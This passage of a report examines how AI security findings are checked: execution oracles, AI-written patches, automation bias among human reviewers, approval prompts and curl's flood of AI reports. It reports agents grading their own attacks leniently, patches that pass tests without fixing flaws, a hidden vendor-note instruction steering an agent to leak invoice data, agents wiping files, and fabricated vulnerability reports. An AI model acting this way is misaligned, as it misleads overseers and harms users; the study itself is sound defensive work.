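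The models seem able to refute false assurances but often don't. In its audits, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of false alarms and only 28% of false assurances. When asked in a separate request to check each claim, it refuted 79% of the claims in false alarms and 76% of those in false assurances. Liu and Gao suggest that the model looks for a check after reading that it is missing, but stops looking after reading that it exists.

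Showing a model the analyser's result makes the two checks less independent, which can increase the share of flaws that both miss. Suppose an analyser wrongly passes 20% of flaws, and a model misses 25% of flaws whatever the analyser reports. Together they miss 0.20 × 0.25 = 5%. But deepseek-chat missed 36% of flaws when the notes wrongly described the code as safe, and at that rate the pair misses 0.20 × 0.36 = 7.2%. A team that wants two independent checks should record the model's verdict before showing it the analyser's result.

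Telling the model to treat assurances as claims to verify raised detection from 64% to 82% on the first set of functions, but the gain on new functions was smaller and not significant (38% to 45%). It worked better to have a separate call check the assurances and then show the model which ones the code contradicted. In a test with hypotheses fixed in advance, this check raised deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances from 54% to 66%, while the gain for qwen-plus, from 78% to 84%, was not significant. The functions were short and the models saw them in isolation, so agents that can explore a whole project may behave differently.

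Checking can also introduce errors. When asked to verify true notes about something a function failed to guarantee, deepseek-chat rejected 45% of them. This tendency to reject alarms may also help explain why models that filter warnings discard so many real flaws.

### Recording skips and unknown results

Any of these checks can pass, fail or produce no usable result, and a pipeline should store the third outcome separately as "unknown". Evron recommends listing every skipped file, function and finding in the report with the reason, and recording errors, timeouts and unreadable replies as "not analysed". This adapts Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's 1975 principle that access control should refuse access by default, so that a fault locks people out and somebody notices. A report might read "No findings in 1,180 of 1,204 files. 17 files skipped as unknown types, 7 without a readable answer",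 which shows that 24 files still need attention.

With GPT-5.4 mini, a weaker model than GPT-5.5, EVIDENT got no usable result for 47 of the 200 warnings. The rule kept these warnings, of which 44 were false alarms and three were real bugs.

Teams can also test directly for findings that are silently lost. Evron suggests changing a program without altering its behaviour, then checking that a known finding survives. Testing the fixed steps this way requires no model or labelled data, and a failure will repeat until someone corrects the rule.

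## Confirming a finding by running code

A model that reads code predicts what the program will do, and so does a second model that reviews the first. If both misunderstand a library function, they make the same wrong prediction. Running the program shows what it does with the actual library, compiler and settings. This is how one test could disprove the OpenSSL finding after more than 80 agents had endorsed it.

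An execution test has three steps. First, a person or a model installs the right version of the target software, with its dependencies and a realistic configuration, in a container or virtual machine that cannot reach real systems. A proof of concept then runs against the target. Finally, a small fixed program, which researchers usually call an oracle, checks whether the target entered a state that it should never reach.

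The model that writes the proof of concept should not also decide whether it worked. *ULYSSES* (Oke, Kotalwar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose agents attack test copies of web applications. The paper includes one agent's script, which checks for success by accepting any server reply that doesn't contain one particular failure message, so an ordinary "page not found" error would pass. When the agents judged their own attacks on a set of small artificial programs, their precision was 42%, compared with 19% for a simpler agent with the same tools.

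Ulysses therefore leaves the decision to an observer, which runs with the target on a separate machine. The agents cannot connect to the parts of the observer that wait for a signal from the target, so they cannot fake one. Oke and colleagues put precision with the observer at 100% "by construction". This figure follows from reporting only what the observer accepts, so it does not measure how often the observer is wrong.

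### What an observer can and cannot recognise

The most widely used observers are sanitizers, which detect memory errors. The compiler builds extra checks into the program, which then stops as soon as it reads or writes memory it should not. Sanitizers work without a description of what the program is for. But some memory errors, such as reading a single byte too many, are of little use to an attacker, and others occur only in tests that run with privileges no attacker would have.

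Other observers look for something an attacker could gain. *Antiproof* (Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds in a system that scans software for unknown vulnerabilities. To test for an unauthorised read, the observer puts a long random value in a protected file and accepts the proof only if the agent can state that value. The value is practically impossible to guess, so a correct answer means that the file's content leaked.

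| Forbidden effect | What the observer checks | System |
|---|---|---|
| Memory error | A sanitizer stopped the program | Antiproof |
| Unauthorised file read | The agent states a secret from a protected file | Both |
| Unauthorised file creation | The expected file exists on the target | Both |
| Running commands on the server | A planted script has run, or the target has connected to the observer | Both |
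| Bypassing the login | The agent reached a protected page or holds a valid session | Both |
| Reading or changing a database | The agent states a planted record, or the record has changed | Ulysses |
| Gaining administrator rights | The agent reached an administrators' page | Ulysses |
| Service outage | The program has died, hung or stopped responding | Antiproof |

One observer can confirm many types of flaw because it checks a flaw's effect rather than its cause. According to Shakevsky and colleagues, the observer for command execution can confirm nine of the ten most exploited weakness types in a 2025 ranking. The exception is cross-site scripting, which takes effect in a visitor's browser. Ulysses doesn't cover it either, so neither system could have confirmed the WordPress flaw that all six models missed.

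A check that ignores the cause might wrongly confirm a particular finding, because a different flaw could produce the same effect. When Ulysses starts from a reported flaw, it also checks that the successful request went to the right part of the application and used the right kind of attack.

Flaws that depend on what an application is meant to allow are harder to confirm by running code. Suppose an accounting program lets employees approve their own expense claims. Nothing crashes, no secret leaks, and the server does what its code specifies. Whether this is a flaw depends on the company's rules, so an observer can detect it only after somebody has written the relevant rule as a test. Antiproof has a model write such tests for individual findings. A program then runs the test, but the model has decided what counts as a violation, so this leaves some of the uncertainty that execution was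 supposed to remove.

Running code can also confirm a finding that isn't a flaw. Some servers exist to run their users' code, and an observer that detects when commands run may report this feature as a flaw. Shakevsky and colleagues acknowledge that Antiproof can confirm attacks that a project doesn't regard as a threat, but add that maintainers have dismissed flaws that attackers later exploited.

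### Antiproof's confirmed findings

Antiproof starts with static detectors that a model wrote and refined using known vulnerabilities. Each candidate finding then goes through two tests. In the first, a proof of concept has to trigger a violation in a copy of the software with added checks. In the second, an agent has to attack an unmodified copy over a network and gain one of the listed capabilities. One model builds the test environment and another audits it. The researchers then review the environments and observers by hand, which is much less work than reviewing every finding because many findings share them.

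The researchers scanned 50 widely used open-source projects, with 136 million lines of code between them:

| Stage | Number | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates from the detectors | 17,574 | 100% |
| Passed the first test | 1,212 | 6.9% |
| Passed the second test | 510 | 2.9% |

The scan cost $2,828, or about $5.50 for each finding that passed both tests. The researchers picked 100 of these for manual review and disclosure, and had received 12 CVE numbers when they published.

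They give no false-positive rate for the 510 confirmations. Most of the candidates were probably harmless, so the base rate matters here too. If the tests wrongly accepted one harmless candidate in 200, roughly 85 of the 510 confirmations would be false. A random secret makes errors by the observer itself very unlikely. Errors are more likely to come from a test environment that is easier to attack than a real installation, for example because a protection is switched off. Such an error can affect every finding tested in that environment.

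Shakevsky and colleagues measured recall separately, on 66 known vulnerabilities. Antiproof with gpt-5.5 detected 64 of them. The same model found an average of 37 when it scanned the code directly for up to 30 minutes per target. The researchers had looked for common patterns in more than 400 earlier vulnerability reports from the tested projects, so recall on unfamiliar flaws may well be lower.

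### What a failed attempt means

A proof of concept can fail because the finding is false or because the attack was too hard to build. Oke and colleagues' main test separates the two, because all 25 of its web vulnerabilities were real. Ulysses had one run at each vulnerability with each amount of information:

| Information given to the agents, besides the source code | Vulnerabilities confirmed |
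|---|---|
| Facts from the public advisory, such as the type of flaw and the affected component | 10 of 25 |
| Warnings from the static analyser Semgrep | 3 of 25 |
| Nothing | 4 of 25 |

Even with the advisory, Ulysses failed to produce a working proof for 15 real vulnerabilities. A pipeline that discarded every finding without one would have lost all 15.

One of the 25 was a flaw in rConfig, a program for managing network equipment, that let a logged-in user download files from outside the intended folder. Without hints, the planning agent found the vulnerable code, but then noticed a component that blocks this kind of attack elsewhere in the program and failed to establish that the vulnerable page was open to attack. With Semgrep's warnings, which included the right line, Ulysses produced a working proof.

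A successful attempt is much stronger evidence than a failed one if the observer rarely accepts false findings. If s is the probability that an attempt succeeds when the flaw is real, and e is the probability that the observer accepts a false finding, a success multiplies the odds that the finding is real by s/e, and a failure multiplies them by (1 − s)/(1 − e). With s = 0.4, as in Ulysses' best condition, and an assumed e of 0.001, a finding that started at 50% rises to 99.8% after a success but falls only to 37.5% after a failure. With s = 0.16, the rate without hints, a failure lowers it only to 46%.

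A failed attack is more informative when the attacker is better, but s is hard to know for a new target. In the Antiproof scan, 65 of the 190 OpenBSD findings that passed the first test also passed the second, compared with 3 of 180 for FreeBSD, a similar operating system. The FreeBSD findings may have been less useful to an attacker, or the agents may have struggled with the environment. Success may also depend on the information an agent receives. Antiproof with gpt-5.3-codex succeeded on 62 of the 66 known vulnerabilities, but on only 51 in a medium-effort run whose prompt left out the facts from static analysis.

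An attempt to confirm a finding can fail for reasons unrelated to the code. The attack may need special hardware, an outside login service or a second vulnerability, or a model's safety filter may block it from writing the attack. These results also count as "unknown". A negative result is stronger evidence against a finding when the finding predicts something specific, such as two responses that differ, and the test reproduces the exact conditions under which it should occur.

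### Testing a patch

A successful attack on patched code shows that the patch failed, but a blocked attack is ambiguous because another input may still get through. For example, a flaw in telnetd, a remote-login program, let attackers log in without a password. A second vulnerability followed four weeks after the first was disclosed, and Shakevsky and colleagues attribute it to insufficient filtering in the first patch.

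Every correct patch blocks the exploit that revealed the flaw, so the share of patches that block it is an upper bound on the share that are correct. The true share can be much lower, because a patch that blocks the exploit may reject only that one input, break a legitimate function, add a new vulnerability or disable the whole feature. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, reports that benchmark scores often don't distinguish stopping a crash from fixing the bug.

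The bound holds only if the test accepts every correct patch. *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated* (2026) benchmarked five frontier models and found that five security tests rejected valid alternative fixes. Correcting those tests raised the models' scores by 3 to 7 percentage points.

### The dispute over AI-written patches

A public argument over how often patches block an exploit without repairing the flaw began in August 2026 with 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities*. The company, which makes a password manager, had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 patch six recent vulnerabilities in software such as Linux and Chrome. All six needed changes in several files, functions or code paths. The researchers varied the prompts and working conditions, generated 6,480 patches, and excluded 400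 because the model appeared to have looked up the official fix.

Of the remaining 6,080 patches, 26.0% fixed the vulnerability without harmful side effects. Another 20.1% fixed it but changed unrelated behaviour, for example by rejecting valid input. The other 53.9% left the vulnerability open, added a new one, or both. More than a third of the patches that closed the vulnerability were fragile. For a flaw in Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, both models often wrote patches that filtered certain characters before they reached an unsafe component, instead of replacing the component, which was the proper repair.

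Trail of Bits, a security consultancy, published a critique in September. Wheeler's *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* reports that Trail of Bits objected that some prompts told the models to apply the wrong fix or forbade testing, and that the models ran only at their default reasoning settings. Excluding cases where a model seemed to have used the official fix, Trail of Bits calculated that 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the supplied exploit, but said this figure greatly overstated how many patches fully repaired the vulnerability.

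The objection about wrong guidance is fair, but wrong guidance explains only a small part of the low success rate. 1Password reports a clean-fix rate of 15% with incorrect guidance and 31% with carefully checked guidance, so removing the misleading prompts would raise the overall rate by about five points. The other two objections are stronger, because an agent that can test its patch and has more time to reason might do considerably better. 1Password has since accepted that its constraints may have limited the results.

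A further weakness is that the 26.0% came partly from grading by language models, as well as from execution tests. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) explains that the same two models graded every patch, the researchers averaged their grades, and people looked at disagreements. The grades could be too harsh or too lenient, and the two models may share errors. The large number of patches is also less reassuring than it looks, because they cover only six vulnerabilities and success varied widely among them.

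TechRadar's *Shock horror* reports that 49.3% of patches left at least one way to exploit the flaw. Trail of Bits found that 14% failed to block the supplied exploit. These figures can both be roughly right. They cover different sets of patches, but together they suggest that about a third of patches stopped the known attack while leaving another one possible.

flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* points out that the study also lacks a human baseline. In the two projects that flyingpenguin could check, the human maintainers' first fix was also defective. Two cases cannot establish a rate, but they suggest that complex vulnerabilities are hard for people to fix too. Neither company was neutral. Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, notes that Trail of Bits had previously employed the 1Password paper's authors and was OpenAI's partner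 in a patching programme that the paper examined critically. Hussain, who also used to work at Trail of Bits, criticises the paper for arithmetic errors and for overlooking earlier research.

Benchmarks with stricter tests better measure what models can do. After checking a patch against the supplied crash, AutoPatchBench (Meta, 2025) runs the patched program on many generated inputs (fuzzing) and compares its behaviour with that of a correctly repaired version. Each extra test lowers the upper bound on the share of correct patches by catching faulty ones that passed the crash check.

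Wheeler reports that the best agent on PatchBench, a 2026 benchmark that also includes measures against memorised fixes, correctly repaired 59% of 213 vulnerabilities in C and C++ code. Of the 213, 67 were not repaired by any agent. Agents have been improving, though. In Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026*, the best agents of early 2026 correctly patched about 45 of 63 vulnerabilities, up from 33 for a 2025 version of Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

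## Human review of model outputs

Running code cannot show whether a confirmed bug puts anyone at risk, and many alerts come with nothing to run, so a person reviews these cases. Whether the reviewer prevents an error depends on how often they notice that the model is wrong and how many cases they have time to examine. A team has to measure both, because a careful reviewer with a long backlog can miss as many attacks as a careless one who keeps up.

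### How analysts respond to a wrong verdict

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount contradictory information. Liu and Gao summarise research that distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they overlook a problem because the system did not flag it.

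The most direct evidence from security work is a randomised trial of a Microsoft agent that triages emails reported as phishing (Bono, 2025, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*). In the trial, 167 professional analysts classified 25 emails each. A control group worked without the agent. A second group saw its verdicts and short explanations, with the emails it labelled malicious at the front of the queue. A third group got the same order but did not know that an agent had sorted the emails. The agent had made no mistakes on the 93 emails in the trial's collection, so Bono planted two mistakes in each queue by labelling one malicious email harmless, with a plausible explanation, and one harmless email malicious.

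| Email and agent's verdict | Analysts wrong, verdict shown | Analysts wrong, control group |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, labelled harmless (planted) | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless, labelled malicious (planted) | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless, labelled correctly | 14% | 35% |
| Malicious, labelled correctly | 12% | 18% |

Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts were almost three times as likely to miss the malicious email that it had cleared. About 26 of the 56 analysts who saw the verdicts missed it, compared with about 9 of the 52 who did not. Each analyst had only one such email.

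It was reasonable for the second group to trust the agent, because Bono had told them that 95% of its harmless verdicts were right, and this was true of their queues. On the 20 emails labelled harmless, analysts who saw the verdict raised four fewer false alarms on average and missed 0.29 more attacks. That trade is worthwhile if a miss is less than about 14 times as bad as a false alarm. In the earlier example of the cost rule for escalation, a miss is as bad as 1,000 reviews.

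The two groups' false-positive rates did not differ significantly, and Bono concludes that analysts do not automatically accept the agent's malicious verdicts. But they did not correct many of the wrong ones either, as about half of the analysts in each group called the harmless email malicious.

Bono, who works for Microsoft, also argues that analysts need not see the emails the agent classifies as harmless, because analysts mostly agree with the agent. The product already closes these emails without review. With them removed, analysts find 3.1 to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, depending on the agent's accuracy and the base rate, mostly because the queue is shorter.

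The number of malicious emails this policy misses depends on the agent's recall, which Microsoft measured internally at about 80%. Of 100 malicious emails, the agent would flag 80, and at the trial's rates analysts would confirm 70 of those. If they also read the closed emails, they would find about 11 of the other 20 with the verdict visible and 17 without it. The true gain is probably smaller, because Bono chose the planted misses at random from ordinary malicious emails, and an email that really fools the agent may fool people too.

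### Errors that reviewers notice and errors they accept

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on this subject that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites. The researchers had 2,784 online workers check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. Each worker saw ten figures presented as an AI system's output, but the researchers had written them to control which were wrong.

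Half of the workers had to supply the right number whenever they rejected a figure, and this extra effort made them reject fewer figures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* presents the result as evidence that people correct less when correcting is more work. That is right but incomplete, because the same workers also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy did not fall (68%, compared with 66% for the others). For security reviewers, the lesson is that agreeing and disagreeing should take equal effort. A form that closes an alert with one click but requires a written justification to reopen it will push people towards closing alerts.

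The kind of error made a much larger difference. Workers caught 82% of misspelt or invented numbers and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of mistakes that required understanding the reporting rules. A security reviewer will probably catch a reference to a nonexistent line more often than a misunderstanding of what valid padding proves, which was the mistake the agents reviewing OpenSSL made.

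People who were more favourable towards AI accepted more of the wrong figures. Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% made no clear difference. People spent an average of 55 seconds on each right figure and 54 seconds on each wrong one, so a manager could not have used reviewing time to find the mistakes.

A model's explanation adds a further risk because the reviewer may start from it instead of the evidence. Suppose a model closes an alert about a late-night login with the explanation that an administrator was doing maintenance. A reviewer who checks only whether administrators work at night will agree, without checking whether it was the administrator who logged in. According to research that Liu and Gao summarise, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the output is easier than doing the task alone. A proof of concept that the reviewer can run in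 a minute is therefore a better explanation than several pages of argument.

A reviewer who reads only a summary also cannot see what it leaves out. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), which describes an AI assistant in a working security operations centre, cites a study of 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. In that study, summaries that a model wrote alone often omitted critical details or introduced errors, while analysts who wrote with the model's help could save effort and produce more readable summaries.

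### Whether experts are less susceptible

Many of these experiments use volunteers doing unfamiliar work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviewed 37 studies and found much weaker evidence of automation bias among experts doing realistic tasks in their own field. Some studies of experts still found the bias, while others did not.

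In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants made an identification, saw advice and could then change their answer. A sample of the public switched to wrong advice at a rate of 9.0%, compared with 3.9% for cadets at West Point, the US military academy. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice, so reviewers trained only to be sceptical may reject some of the model's correct verdicts.

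In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples before and after seeing a model's estimate. The model's estimate moved theirs across a 25% threshold in 67 of 560 assessments. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases and turned a right answer into a wrong one in 38 (7% of all assessments). Time pressure did not make such reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

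Bono's analysts were also professionals doing a familiar kind of task, but their miss rate still rose from 17% to 46%. One difference is that the pathologists and cadets committed to an answer before they saw the advice. It is therefore not safe to expect analysts to resist a wrong verdict just because they are experts.

Security staff seem aware of the danger of over-reliance, which was a central concern in interviews with 25 practitioners for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026). A ten-month field study of 45 analysts, which *It is Not Yet Another Tool* also cites, found that they used language models mainly to interpret technical data and improve their writing, and made the decisions themselves. These studies describe attitudes and habits, so they can't show how often analysts accept a wrong verdict.

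### Why reviewers miss rare attacks

A reviewer who rarely sees an attack has good reason to expect the next case to be harmless, and therefore misses a larger share of the attacks that do occur. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. A simple model shows how it arises without any loss of skill or attention.

Let a reviewer's impression of each case be a number x. For harmless cases it follows a bell curve centred on 0, and for attacks a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the base rate is b, a reviewer who wants to be right as often as possible should report a case when

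x > 1 + ½ ln((1 − b) / b).

At a base rate of 50%, this reviewer misses 16% of attacks. The cut-off rises as the base rate falls, so the reviewer misses 54% of attacks at a base rate of 10% and 90% at 1%. Real people probably shift their cut-off less than this, but they shift it in the same direction. A reviewer who treats a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm would keep the original cut-off at a base rate of 1%. That reviewer would again miss 16% of attacks, but would also raise a false alarm on 16% of harmless cases.

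Tests with a high share of attacks will therefore make reviewers look better than they are in daily work. A fifth of the emails in Bono's queues were malicious, compared with about 12% of the emails that Microsoft's employees report.

### When reviewers disagree with one another

In some cases, nobody can say whether the reviewer was right. For example, whether an agent may install a new software package depends on how much risk the organisation accepts.

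Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, measured this kind of disagreement on 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, most of them deliberately difficult. A language model played three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one focused on compliance. Each reviewer labelled every action as safe, needing approval or forbidden.

Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52. Kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

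κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If two reviewers would agree on 40% of cases by chance, a kappa of 0.52 means they agree on about 71%. In Turan's test, the pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. The cautious and compliance reviewers agreed much better with each other (kappa 0.71) than either did with the pragmatic one.

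The instructions gave the three roles different attitudes to risk, so some disagreement was built in. Human reviewers may agree more or less than the three roles did. A team can measure agreement among its own reviewers by giving two of them the same few dozen cases. If they differ mainly in how much risk they accept, a written policy may help more than a third opinion.

### How many cases one person can examine

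If each case takes 20 minutes to review, one person can handle 24 in an eight-hour day. If the pipeline escalates 60 cases a day, 36 are left over each day, and after five days the backlog is 180 cases, or seven and a half days' work for one person. To finish all 60 in a day, the reviewer would have to spend only eight minutes on each, while keeping the full 20 minutes per case would require two and a half people.

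Skimming every case can catch more attacks than fully reviewing some of them. If a full review recognises 90% of attacks, fully reviewing 24 of the day's 60 cases, chosen at random, catches 0.4 × 0.9 = 36% of the attacks. Skimming all 60 for eight minutes each catches more if it recognises even 40%. Sorting the queue by suspicion first can catch more than either. If the 24 most suspicious cases include 80% of the attacks, full reviews of those cases catch 72%. The other 36 then go unread, so the team has in effect closed them automatically and should hold them to the same standard as any other automatic closure.

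The time per case ranges from minutes to days. Bono's control group needed about 57 minutes for 25 emails, or 2.3 minutes each (the paper labels its times as seconds, but they make sense only as minutes). At that speed, one person could read about 200 emails a day. Reviewing a report of a new software vulnerability can take one person several days.

Long queues may also make each review worse. Turan models a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first C cases and then tires. The probability of recognising a dangerous action after ℓ cases is

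r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

With C = 24, the reviewer in the example would have a 28% chance of recognising an attack in the sixtieth case, and the average over the day would be 78%. Each harmless case the pipeline adds beyond the 24th lowers the chance of catching each later attack by two percentage points, down to a floor of 20%.

Turan applied the model to the 125 actions, with a language model scoring their risk. Above a chosen score, an action went to the simulated reviewer:

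| Reviewer's capacity, C | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In the simulation, escalating every case gave worse results than escalating about two thirds of them. Turan says this follows from the assumed fatigue curve and is not a finding about people. The 2% decline and the 20% floor are invented, and a reviewer who took breaks or stopped after C cases would behave differently. The simulation gives good reason to measure how reviewers' accuracy changes during a shift, but it is not a basis for setting an escalation rate.

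### Approval prompts for agents

Coding agents put the same burden on their users, because the software around an agent often prompts the user to approve each file edit or command before it happens. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing file access between February 2024 and March 2026. Some describe losses, such as wiped drives and deleted home directories, and others describe weaknesses that had not yet caused harm.

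User review contributed to 105 of the 290 reported problems, mistakes by the model to 168, and failures of the surrounding software to 218. In 80 of the 105, the user had switched to a mode that approves everything, and in 31 the approval prompt did not contain enough information for a sensible decision (a report can count under both). For example, a prompt asking to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. These are shares of reported problems, so they don't measure how often approval fails in ordinary use.

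*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports approval rates measured in an experiment on office work rather than coding. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals of some invoices. A hidden instruction in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice lines into a file, which it then asks to send. The tool, recipient and file name all look normal, and only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's rule.

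Eighty unpaid volunteers made 12 decisions each, half of them on unsafe requests, with one of four kinds of prompt:

| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Also the user's rule and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

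Most of the improvement came from adding information. The last two prompts contain the same facts, but the final one adds a sentence on how they are connected, for example that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows. After adjustment, the linked version performed 7.9 percentage points better, with a 95% interval from 3.8 points worse to 19.7 points better, so the benefit of linking the facts is uncertain.

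Better prompts also take more of reviewers' time. The linked version took twice as long as the short description, and volunteers still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. The key sentence in the linked version also has to be correct. In a separate test, the software that traces a file's history detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and a reviewer would get no warning about the rest.

An overall approval rate is a poor measure of review quality. If 1% of requests were unsafe, people using the short description would approve about 91% of all requests and let through more than half of the unsafe ones. A perfect reviewer would approve 99% of all requests. A vendor's high approval rate may reflect careless users or an agent that rarely makes dangerous requests.

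Zhong and colleagues propose asking users for approval less often. Their file system, YoloFS, holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them, so the user can review the combined effect of a session once instead of approving each command. The system still requires approval before sensitive accesses, because reading a secret cannot be undone. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS needed fewer user interactions and matched the usual success rate of 99%. On 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes would still have needed the user's approval, and the user might have missed the problem.

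### What happened to curl

The software project curl has had a failure of quality and then a failure of capacity. curl transfers data over networks and has an estimated 30 billion installations. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, has published figures on the security reports it receives.

In 2025 the main complaint was fabrication. Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week* of 19 September 2025 describes two reports, received in one week, whose demonstration code did not use curl. His October 2026 talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, analyses another example, in which the supposedly faulty function did not exist and the crash record was invented. In the last full week before the new year, nine reports arrived and one was real, but some of the others took substantial time to disprove, according to his newsletter of 27 December 2025, which also mentions a report of 736 lines.

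AI tools were already useful to other people. Researchers gave the project 809 findings from ZeroPath and Aisle, and Stenberg's newsletter of 17 October 2025 reports that about 15% were confirmed problems. The team therefore examined nearly 700 findings that were not confirmed in order to fix about 120 that were.

On 1 February 2026 curl stopped paying rewards for vulnerability reports. It also left the reporting platform HackerOne, but Stenberg soon called leaving a mistake, and the project returned to the platform in March, still without rewards. Reports became less frequent at first, though Stenberg wrote in his newsletter of 12 February 2026 that fabricated ones still arrived.

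The number of accurate reports then rose above its earlier level. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and that 15% to 16% of them were confirmed vulnerabilities, a share at or above the level before AI-written reports. Ending the rewards may have driven away the worst submitters, but the models had also improved, so the timing does not show which mattered more.

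The pace kept rising. In his newsletter of 18 April 2026, Stenberg reported an average of one report every 20 hours. In his newsletter of 18 May 2026, he wrote that 18 had arrived in one 24-hour period that month, as many as in two months two years earlier. By the end of May, the rate was four to five times that of 2024, according to *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026).

Better reports take longer to judge. According to the October talk, each one takes hours to days of effort, and the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed a problem. Someone has to understand the claim, decide whether it is a vulnerability, find out when the bug entered the code and write a public advisory. If an assessment takes four hours and 15.5% of reports are real, finding each confirmed vulnerability takes about 26 hours of assessment. At four hours each, the 18 reports from that day in May would occupy one person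 for nine working days.

The talk also quotes an example from the company Contrast Security. An AI scan of a program with 1.8 million lines cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at 30 minutes each would take 1,780 hours and cost $128,000.

curl's maintainers responded by rationing their attention. The load had kept Stenberg from reviewing other changes before the June release (Stenberg's newsletter of 5 June 2026). In July the project accepted no vulnerability reports at all, and Stenberg later called this possibly its best decision in a long while. By September the team again had what Stenberg's newsletter of 5 September 2026 calls an "extensive queue". Since 26 October, people have had to report less serious flaws in public, where anyone can help to assess them.

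Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for the programming language Go, doubts that outsiders can help much. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026), he argues that the bottleneck has moved from finding possible flaws to deciding which are real, and that maintainers cannot rely on a stranger's judgement for that. curl's public process will test this view.

Rationing risks delaying reports of serious flaws. On 15 September the project received a report from Anthropic's scanning service about one of its worst flaws in a long time. Under rare conditions, a malicious server could run its own code on a computer uploading data to it. The team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought its next release forward by two weeks. If the report had arrived in early July, it might have waited a month.

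The same service sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities in November. The maintainers confirmed five (11%) and classed 36 (80%) as ordinary bugs, three as not bugs and one as completely wrong. That last report had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability it described. About 43% of reports earlier in 2026 had been ordinary bugs, but the comparison is rough because the project had since adopted a stricter standard for what counts as a vulnerability.

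The model was right about the code in 41 of 45 cases but usually wrong about whether the problem mattered for security. Automated execution tests would not have separated vulnerabilities from ordinary bugs, since many of the ordinary bugs came with code that reproduced them. Stenberg's team had to decide whether anyone would use curl in the way that triggered the problem. By Stenberg's count, the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by November.

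### Judging before seeing the verdict

The simplest way to limit automation bias is to have reviewers record their own answer before seeing the model's. Liu and Gao cite research in which this reduced over-reliance on AI advice. Reviewers can still wrongly defer to the model, as the pathologists who abandoned right answers did, but their first answer stays on record and a second person can review disagreements.

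On Bono's figures, if the agent misses 20% of malicious emails and analysts who see its verdicts accept 46% of those misses, 9.2% of all malicious emails get past both. At the control group's acceptance rate of 17%, 3.4% do. Both results may be too low, because genuine misses are probably harder to spot than planted ones.

Independent review loses much of the time the model was supposed to save. The control group, which did not see the model's verdict, also raised false alarms on 35% of the harmless emails, compared with 14% when analysts saw it. A team might therefore reserve independent review for cases where a miss would do serious harm.

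Hiding only the model's less certain predictions takes less effort, but it changes which errors people make. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a study of clinicians, found that withholding some predictions reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased the number of misses. A security team whose model withholds uncertain predictions should check how analysts handle those cases.

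### Seeded cases and audits of closed cases

A team can measure its reviewers by seeding their normal queue with cases whose answers are known, as Bono did with the planted errors. This works only if reviewers can't recognise the seeded cases, which should include attacks the model has wrongly labelled harmless. A small number of cases gives only a rough estimate. For example, a reviewer who catches 15 of 20 seeded attacks could have a true catch rate anywhere from 51% to 91%.

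Seeding may also counter the prevalence effect, because reviewers see attacks more often. It is less clear that seeding keeps reviewers suspicious of the model. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, workers whose first three figures were all wrong were no better at catching later errors than workers whose first three were all right. Telling reviewers which seeds they missed might work better, but the experiment did not test that.

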